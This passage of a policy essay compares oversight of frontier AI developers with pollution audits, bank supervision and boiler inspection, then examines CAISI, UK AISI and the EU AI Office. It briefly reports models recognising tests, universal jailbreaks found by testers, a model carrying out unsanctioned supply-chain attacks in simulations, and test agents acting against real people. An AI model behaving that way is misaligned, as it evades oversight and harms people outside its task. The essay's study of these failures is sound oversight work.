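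Re-checks of AI evaluations would have to be more common than re-checks of audits in Gujarat. If an auditor falsifies its reports on ten plants, and each report has an independent 20% chance of a re-check, the chance that none is re-checked is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At the same rate, an evaluator who reviews only one model a year and falsifies that report would avoid a re-check 80% of the time. Since there are few frontier models, repeating at least part of every important evaluation seems affordable.

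Pay for accuracy is much harder to transfer to AI evaluation. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it, so two honest teams testing the same pipe should get similar numbers. AI evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because one is better at drawing out its abilities or had more time. If their pay depended on agreeing with each other, they would have a reason to stick to familiar tests and avoid looking for new dangers.

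Even after the reform, plants knew the dates of audit visits in advance and could run their pollution controls properly for the day. AI evaluators have a similar problem with models that can recognise a test, and changing who pays the evaluators does not address it.

The experiment also did not test whether a levy on companies would work as well, since the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. I expect the effect on auditors' honesty to transfer better than the effect on pollution, which relied on a regulator that could shut plants down.

 

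### Accountants and boiler inspectors

Financial auditing has the same problem, and legislators have mostly worked around it. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the American energy company Enron, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. According to Tech Policy Press, it ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act put the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit body that decides who may audit, investigates misconduct and sets fines. It also restricted the other services auditors can sell to their clients. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt this.

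Companies still pay their auditors. When Duflo and colleagues published their experiment in 2013, they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Stopping AI evaluators from selling consultancy to the developers they assess would be sensible and fairly easy, but an evaluator would still depend on the developer for its next evaluation.

German boiler inspectors started with a better incentive. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, one of a group of organisations that now inspect products from cars to medical devices. An association that insures a boiler loses money if its inspector misses a crack, so it has a reason to be strict even when the owner would prefer leniency.

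An AI evaluator that also insured the developer would have the same reason. But boilers were numerous and their accidents were local, so an insurer could estimate the risk and survive a claim. The worst AI accidents might have no precedent and affect many countries at once. Tech Policy Press acknowledges that this makes insurance incentives hard to create and thinks they would also need strong liability laws.

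### Examiners inside the banks

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, assign teams of examiners to the largest American banks. The banks cannot choose or dismiss them. Resident examiners work on a bank's premises for long periods, so they can follow its business as it develops.

Wills explains in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that bank supervisors can review internal documents and risk assessments, interview employees at every level and evaluate new products before launch. They can do this routinely, without opening an investigation. They can also choose how to respond. A supervisor might start with informal advice, then require the bank to change its practices, and turn to formal enforcement if the bank doesn't cooperate.

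Conti-Brown and Vanatta's *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* contrasts this discretion with bright-line rules. In their account, banks and public officials manage financial risk together, but the officials can't give up control of the remaining risk. AI is similar, since the public would bear much of the harm from a serious accident even if the developer had followed every rule.

The 2008 financial crisis raised doubts about how examiners used their powers. In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked the finance professor David Beim to study what had gone wrong, as Beim (2014) later told the Senate. Beim's report described a culture too risk-averse to respond quickly to new problems. Many of the people he heard from believed that supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks", which made them less aggressive in looking for problems and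 following up on them.

The examiners' deference was understandable. They needed good relationships with bankers to do their jobs, and Bloomberg News, in *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*, notes that they often believed a non-confrontational style would help. An examiner who antagonises a bank may get slower answers and fewer candid conversations, even if the bank has a legal duty to cooperate. Resident examiners relied on this access to stay well informed, which gave them a reason to avoid conflict.

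One supervisor told Beim that he had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Senior officials at the New York Fed asked Beim to remove the quotation, and he refused, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). The report relies largely on staff's beliefs about their own institution, so it doesn't measure how often deference led to a bad decision. But employees had little obvious reason to invent criticisms of their own work.

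The complaints continued after Congress gave the Federal Reserve more power in 2010, so the added authority had apparently not solved the cultural problem. The opening remarks at a 2014 U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 113-570*) cited former employees' reports about examination teams as signs that the New York Fed had returned to business as usual.

Doubts returned in 2023, when First Republic Bank, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) ranks them as the second, third and fourth largest bank failures in American history by nominal assets. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated its weaknesses as it grew, and that when they did find problems, they didn't do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed.

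These cases probably make supervision look worse than it is, because bank failures are public and hardly anyone hears when a private warning leads a bank to change course. The cases do show that an overseer with access, expertise and legal power can still act too late.

### Wills's case for supervising AI developers

Wills thinks supervision is worth its risks for frontier AI. In the fuller article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he sets three conditions for using it: that no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, that the objective is important enough to outweigh the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and that supervision can achieve it.

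His argument for the first condition is close to Coglianese and Lazer's, since he thinks AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. He adds that many of the most serious risks are still speculative. Supervisors could begin by collecting information and spreading good safety practices among developers, then intervene more forcefully if they found evidence of serious risk. They could also learn about internal deployment and new capabilities before the public does.

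Wills proposes a law that would bar developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Developers would file regular reports, and supervisors could ask for more information and observe internal meetings. In serious cases, supervisors could delay a release, require changes to a system or revoke a developer's licence.

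Wills acknowledges that supervisors might use their discretion arbitrarily, leave companies unsure how to comply or block useful innovations. Their access to confidential material would make them a target for hackers. They might also defer too much to companies, especially when those companies can pay far more than the government. He hopes that public service and real decision-making power will attract talented people anyway, and believes careful design can keep these problems under control.

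The third condition is the hardest to satisfy. Wills points out that governments already supervise industries that know more than their regulators, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines. Aviation is a mixed example after the 737 MAX, although delegation contributed a lot to that failure and his proposal doesn't require it. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills's work, finds finance a more informative comparison than nuclear power and treats regulatory capture as the main problem to solve.

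Drawing on experience in banking, a government could move supervisors between developers every few years and have a second team, without personal ties to the company, review their conclusions. However, a supervisor who had just learned how one developer trains its models would have to start again at another. The government could also set a deadline for fixing each serious finding and, if the company misses it, require a senior official to explain why in writing. This would have been useful at Silicon Valley Bank, where part of the problem was that supervisors did not follow through on their findings.

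AI supervisors would lack some of the tools that bank examiners have. An examiner can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum and with the figures for many similar banks. There are only a few frontier developers, and there is no agreed measure of how close a model is to causing a disaster. AI supervisors would therefore have to rely much more on their own judgement, and deference to developers does the most damage when decisions depend on judgement.

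Legal powers also matter. A bank can't end its examiners' access because it dislikes their conclusions, but an AI company can decline to renew a voluntary agreement with an evaluator.

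## The American and British government testing bodies

The American and British governments both test frontier models by agreement with the companies. Neither country's testing body can order a company to hand over a model, postpone a release or fix a fault. Companies take part because they get free expert testing and better relations with the government, and perhaps because they worry about what other officials might do if they refused.

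### What the American agreements provide

The Biden administration set up the American body in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". But the centre's work stayed largely the same, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It still tested whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

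On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that these partnerships "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding, which usually state the parties' intentions without binding them). Tom's Hardware reported that all five major American labs were taking part, but it did not count Meta among them.

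The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do research with the companies. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. Officials from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Officials there could presumably compare a model's answers about weapons with secret information that university and nonprofit evaluators aren't allowed to see. But outsiders can't check conclusions based on classified evidence.

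By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that the developers had not released. This is a respectable number for a small office, but it is not a good measure of how thorough the tests were, since several evaluations may have covered the same model. CAISI's announcement did not give the length of the tests or describe what a company should do if the testers found something alarming.

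All of this remains voluntary, so a company can leave the arrangement, withhold a particular model or ignore the results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. Congress has not given the centre permanent legal standing, so an administration can change its role without a new law. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

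### A lost director and a halt to publishing

In April 2026 the centre hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as its director. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but the White House removed him after four days. The Washington Post reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the administration, and in March the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons.

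It is reasonable to worry about someone who moves straight from a company to the body that tests its models. Selling their shares removes the financial conflict but not any loyalty to old colleagues. However, if the administration removed Burns because of its quarrel with Anthropic, as the reports suggest, then the White House was applying a political test to a technical job. That would also discourage other researchers from applying, and the centre can't easily find this expertise outside the companies.

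Chris Fall replaced Burns but resigned after a few months. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre still had no permanent director. The head of NIST, its parent institute, was also running the centre.

In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that this was a pause while the government carried out a new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In August, the administration finished the main document the order required, and members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November, AP found that the centre was still not publishing.

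For comparison, AP says the American road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the results and sets national standards. Buyers can use the results even if the manufacturer dislikes them. CAISI never had the power to set binding standards, so publishing its findings was one of the few ways it could put pressure on a company. Since June, a developer with a poor result has had much less to fear from the public, customers or competitors.

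The government exercised editorial control itself, so no developer needed a contractual right to block publication for this to happen. Even when a company's agreement with a state tester guarantees the tester's freedom to publish, the government can therefore still prevent publication.

### The Mythos and Fable decision

The US government has strong powers over frontier developers, but CAISI doesn't hold them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this effectively took both models off the market. The government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before Anthropic could release them again.

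The evaluations had little influence on this decision, although it looks like the kind for which a government would want a technical testing body. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Mythos only days before it went offline, and Fall received a briefing on its capabilities. Commerce formally made the decision after a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

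Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, but Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI also had a marginal role when the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it. Much of this account comes from unnamed officials and Politico's reporting, and people who lose an argument inside government have reasons to complain about how the other side won. Still, CAISI's findings were not decisive in any of the reported versions.

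The episode could encourage or discourage voluntary testing. Companies have seen that the government can stop them selling a model, so they have more reason to keep officials informed. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, and that Google gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model the same month. But a company can't expect a good test result to protect it if the decision depends on who has influence with the president. It may conclude that lobbying the White House is more useful than helping the testers.

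### A testing framework that outsiders can't read

On 2 June, President Trump gave officials 60 days to write a framework for testing advanced models. The framework was to define which models qualify and set rules for giving the government access up to 30 days before release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) lists the subjects officials expected the framework to cover, including confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk. The order classifies the process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. It also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so companies may decline to take part.

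A White House official announced on 3 August that the administration had finalised the tests. The official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The next day, officials went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies. The White House did not publish the framework, and more than a month later CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished.

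The companies had more influence over the framework than the public did. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials shared a draft and the industry returned it with its red lines. When officials presented the final version, they did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even the companies in the room had to rely on memory. This is a strange way to run a safety process, because an engineer who has to decide whether a new model qualifies can't look up the definition, and two companies may remember it differently.

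The definition seems to have been loose. One of Axios' sources paraphrased it as the government telling companies "you know when you're making a new frontier model". Sources also said the framework did not specify how companies should contact the government or who would review the models, and had no process for reporting incidents to the public.

Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that companies that missed the meeting might have to decide whether to opt in without having seen the terms. Scientists and advocacy groups could not see the terms at all.

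The government has good reason to keep its exact cyber tests secret. If it published them, developers could train their models to do well on them, and attackers could learn which abilities worry officials most. That reason doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model, the deadlines or the rules on conflicts of interest. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

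The Next Web argues that classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview in practice create a barrier to release that companies can't publicly challenge. The export controls on Anthropic make this plausible, since a developer that releases a model without offering it for review risks having Commerce restrict it afterwards. If The Next Web is right, the framework may have some of the force of a licensing system without the usual published criteria and appeals.

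### Moving closer to the White House

By October the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and he has created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy.

The administration also planned to change who supervised the centre's staff. CNA, relaying a report in The Information on 12 October, said that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November, two former officials told AP that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

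Some critics fear that this will politicise decisions about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that the administration increasingly treats model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks that this overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights, and that officials should explain such decisions in public.

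Others argue that working closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos decision gives this argument some support, since others had the influence even though CAISI had the expertise. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for bringing the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions.

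But the White House may already have had a large part in running the centre. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it jointly about six months earlier, around April. If so, the centre was under joint management when it stopped publishing and played little part in the Mythos decision. Its closeness to the White House had not yet brought it much influence or, apparently, any new money. The White House could still prove the critics wrong by giving the testers a formal role in release decisions and letting them publish again, neither of which requires the staff to keep their distance from the president.

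This threat to independence is political capture of the kind Stigler described. It differs from the one that pollution auditors faced in Gujarat, because the companies don't choose CAISI's staff or pay their salaries. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. It may want a capable government tester for good reasons, such as credible evidence that its models are safe, but it may also prefer a single federal body that it already knows to many state regulators.

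### UK AISI's access and reach

The British government set up UK AISI in November 2023. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it too is part of the government and under ministers' control. DSIT (2026) reports that by March 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, secured access agreements with the major developers and grown to more than 100 technical staff. Transformer puts the institute's total staff at more than three times CAISI's.

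UK AISI, like its American counterpart, relies on voluntary agreements for access. It says it receives leading models before release and works with companies closely enough to have "privileged access to their development approaches". It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. How useful this access is depends on the model and the time available.

Much of UK AISI's influence comes from finding faults that developers want to fix. It tested the biological safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic models and found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, which get round a model's safeguards on many different requests. It has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A company that learns of a weakness before release can fix it before criminals find it.

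Some of these findings reach the public through the developers. Transformer found that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by CAISI. This is weak evidence that the British institute is more effective, because some of CAISI's work is classified and companies decide what goes into their own system cards. CAISI had also helped OpenAI and Anthropic strengthen their filters earlier.

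UK AISI also publishes under its own name. On 28 September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on. UK AISI has also disclosed that AI agents in one of its own routine cyber tests took sustained action against real people and organisations. It is a good sign that the institute disclosed this when it could have kept it quiet. The American centre was not publishing any assessments at the time.

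The British institute has an audience within its own government, which CAISI seems to have lacked. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the institute's findings as informing policy, contacts with national security partners and day-to-day discussions with AI companies. A regulator with legal powers could act on what the institute learns, but the institute can't make it do so.

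Personal connections also help. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Leung previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and the institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These people know what to ask the companies, but they may also share some of the companies' assumptions, the kind of cultural capture that Kwak described in finance. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, also worked at OpenAI, where he led alignment work. The British government seems to treat such a background as a qualification, although the White House treated it as a reason to remove Burns.

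### Comparing the budgets

According to press reports, Britain spends far more than the United States on its testing body, but the reports differ on how much more. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while AP reports that the British budget is about eight times the American one. Both can be right, because there is more than one reasonable figure for each country's spending.

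DSIT has set aside £240 million for UK AISI, an average of £60 million a year, in a four-year research settlement that began in 2026–27. The institute gives its own funding as £66 million per financial year. Both news organisations report that the American body receives $10 million a year from Congress. Transformer also reports a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million.

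The table shows how many times larger the British budget is under each choice, assuming an exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound.

| British figure | Compared with $10 million | Compared with $15 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £60 million a year (about $80 million) | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| £66 million a year (about $88 million) | 8.8 | 5.9 |

Most of the disagreement is about whether to count the loan. The ratio of about eight is better for comparing lasting support, because the loan ends after two years. The ratio of five or six better reflects what the two bodies could spend this year.

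Neither ratio measures the two countries' testing capacity exactly. CAISI can borrow evaluators from other agencies, and their salaries may not appear in its budget. UK AISI also funds grants and general research, and it has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. But the difference is large enough that accounting for these factors is unlikely to reverse it.

The funding gap may widen. In October the British government announced another £120 million for the institute, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. If the government spread this over the same four years, the institute's average funding would rise to £90 million a year. In the United States, a House bill would put CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most congressional budget rules currently allow it.

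### The American request about British testing

UK AISI lost access despite its funding. In September 2026 it learned that Anthropic would not give it Mythos 5.1. In a letter quoted by ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the model's release that no organisation outside the United States had access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, which carries a Bloomberg report, adds that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

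On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Its two unnamed sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. Kelly (2026) noted the next day in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this would be Anthropic's second refusal within a month. Nobody has established whether the White House was also behind the first.

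The White House reportedly made a request, and the reports mention no legal order. But after the export controls in June, a company had good reason to treat it as more than a request. The British government was also in an awkward position, because UK AISI's agreements were with the companies and the objection came from a foreign government that was not a party to them.

British ministers lobbied American officials and the companies over the following weeks, including at the United Nations in New York and at a gathering that King Charles hosted in Scotland. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that American developers could now give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration.

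The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list all of them, so it is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing everything they shared before. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also notes that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access.

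Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the restriction may have begun earlier. Even a short interruption matters when a company may allow only a few days for testing before it releases a model.

Narayan acknowledged that the settlement might not last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that UK AISI can't take its privileged access for granted and should do more work that doesn't depend on it. They suggest that it help British evaluation companies grow and research ways to verify what AI developers and AI agents have done. Several other national institutes already use UK AISI's free testing software, Inspect. These are sensible ways to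 keep the institute useful, but the British government couldn't use any of them to find out what an unreleased model can do.

### Whether voluntary access gives companies a hold

A tester that hopes to see a company's next model might soften its report on the current one, agree to a short deadline or avoid asking for deeper access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between outside evaluators and the companies they assess. Government testers are less exposed to this pressure than private ones, because they don't need the company's money and their governments can offer or withhold other favours, but they still need access to its models.

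The public record contains little sign that UK AISI has been lenient with anyone. It published its criticism of GPT-6 Astra four days after Politico reported that OpenAI might withhold new models, although an institute worried about losing access might have waited. It has also said publicly that it can break every system it tests. Developers seem to accept this, probably because the findings help them and a refusal would look bad.

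However, the record would look much the same if the institute were holding back in small ways. Nobody outside the institute can compare a published report with the draft, or count the tests that staff decided not to propose. A parliamentary committee with the right security clearance could get the best evidence by comparing what the institute tells ministers privately with what it publishes.

Companies would also have less power over the testing bodies if refusals were public, because a refusal would then count against the company. UK AISI could regularly publish which models it requested, when it received them, which versions it got and which requests companies refused. It did this for one model in its letter about Mythos 5.1.

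The American request made such a list less informative while it was in force. A company that wanted to stay on good terms with the White House would have withheld its model whether the model was excellent or dangerous. Companies with a bad reason for silence were therefore harder to identify, as they are when some developers really have no test results.

The clearest interference in 2026 came from the White House, which stopped CAISI's publications and reportedly asked companies to withhold models from British government testers. The companies' role is harder to judge. Anthropic may have made its decision on Mythos 5.1 independently. If so, the decision shows that a developer can refuse a government tester without any legal penalty.

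Britain's reliance on voluntary access may also make it less willing to regulate American developers. Its government has presented itself as an honest broker and has regulated AI much less than the European Union has. Some British politicians want stricter rules for these developers, but a minister considering them has to ask whether the companies would respond by ending their cooperation with UK AISI. No published evidence shows that this concern has stopped a law, but the incentive to avoid such rules exists as long as access depends on the companies' goodwill.

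Parliament could end the companies' freedom to refuse early access by making it a legal condition of selling a model in Britain. The American government could still forbid them to give that access, and a company would then have to choose between breaking American rules and staying out of the British market.

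## The EU AI Office and its code of practice

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can act through its AI Office to compel a developer to hand over information about a general-purpose AI model and give officials access to the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it, whereas UK AISI would have to accept the refusal.

The AI Office's power comes from the AI Act, an EU law that entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most advanced ones have extra duties because these models may pose "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*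 (2026), the duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models released before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

### What the Commission can demand

Under Article 53, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must also test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office; and protect the models against cyberattacks.

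Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents a developer has drawn up under these duties and any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines (*The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm's commentary published by Mondaq).

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even when the paperwork is complete. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the evaluation, and it can request access to the model through the developer's API or other technical means, including source code. This seems broad enough to cover white-box access, but the article does not mention weights or activations, so a developer might contest a request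 for them.

After a bad finding, Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a developer to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can also have the developer restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it.

Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion would therefore risk a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaching its duties under the Act, ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

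These fines make silence more expensive for developers than in the risk-score example. Some developers might still prefer a fine if an honest answer would lead to a more expensive recall.

The AI Office has narrower powers over models than bank examiners have over banks. Mondaq describes interviews and inspections of company premises only for certain AI systems, such as those a company builds on its own model. The Office could therefore presumably inspect OpenAI's offices over ChatGPT, but its right to do so over the underlying model alone is less clear. A recall would apply only to the EU market, so the company could keep using the model internally elsewhere.

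### What developers report under the code

The Act does not specify in detail how a developer should assess a systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides much of this detail. Signing is voluntary, and developers who sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

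The safety and security chapter is an example of what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. Each signatory writes a framework describing how it will assess and control risks and what level of risk it considers acceptable, and sends it to the AI Office. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

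By the time it releases a model, the signatory also sends the AI Office a report covering the risk assessment, the safeguards, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office receives the report without redactions unless national security law requires them. The signatory does not have to publish the full report, and has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

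The chapter also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

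Signatories must also decide who in the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company must give people in these roles enough staff, money, computing power and information. This could help with the problem at Boeing, where employees knew about dangers but had no clear duty to report them. It would be more useful if AI company employees could also report directly to the AI Office, and the Act gives them a way to do so. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with developers, and a separate channel for companies that build products on their models.

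### When outsiders must test a model

With two exceptions, the code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. Signatories must give the evaluators adequate access, information and time.

First, a signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already been through the process. This avoids repeating tests for a minor update. But the developer makes the comparison, and it may miss a dangerous ability that the earlier model lacked. Finding such abilities is a large part of an outside evaluator's job.

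A signatory can also go ahead without a qualified evaluator if it searched early and couldn't find one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is reasonable while there are few good evaluators, but it gives a developer little incentive to help the field grow.

Whether the Act itself requires outside testing is debatable. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports the Commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that developers of very capable models are obliged to use external experts. Article 55 requires testing and risk assessment but doesn't mention external experts, and a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to independent external testing only "as appropriate". A developer that hasn't signed the code could argue that testing by its own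 staff is enough.

The developer also chooses the evaluator and normally pays for the work, just as plants chose and paid their auditors under Gujarat's old audit system. The AI Office is trying to limit this conflict of interest by developing a way to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The participants suggested changes to how the AI Office would score financial and management independence.

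A public score would make it embarrassing to hire a weak evaluator, but the AI Office would still need to assign evaluators itself or have some of their tests repeated, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

The AI Office is also considering evaluators who work inside a developer. It has invited experts to a workshop in January 2027, where they may discuss what such evaluators can publish and on what grounds a developer could redact or delay a report. The European Commission's *Call for participants* also raises the question of who should grade these evaluators and mentions the AI Office as one possibility.

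### Who signed

Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral among the code's signatories. Amazon also signed, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The first list of signatories, which the Commission published that August, included no Chinese developers.

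A developer that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the AI Act. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies to sign the code or comply with its three chapters another way. If so, Meta has gained less by refusing than it might seem, since officials will judge its practices against much the same standard. But it may have to answer more questions, because the AI Office can't start from a shared set of commitments.

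### How the code was written

Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting. Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice* reported nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, industry representatives, academics, civil society groups and independent experts. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, wrote the text in four working groups. They published three drafts before the final version and took comments on each.

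The chairs also held separate workshops with developers, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and brief contributions to very large online meetings. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access and had helped them weaken the code.

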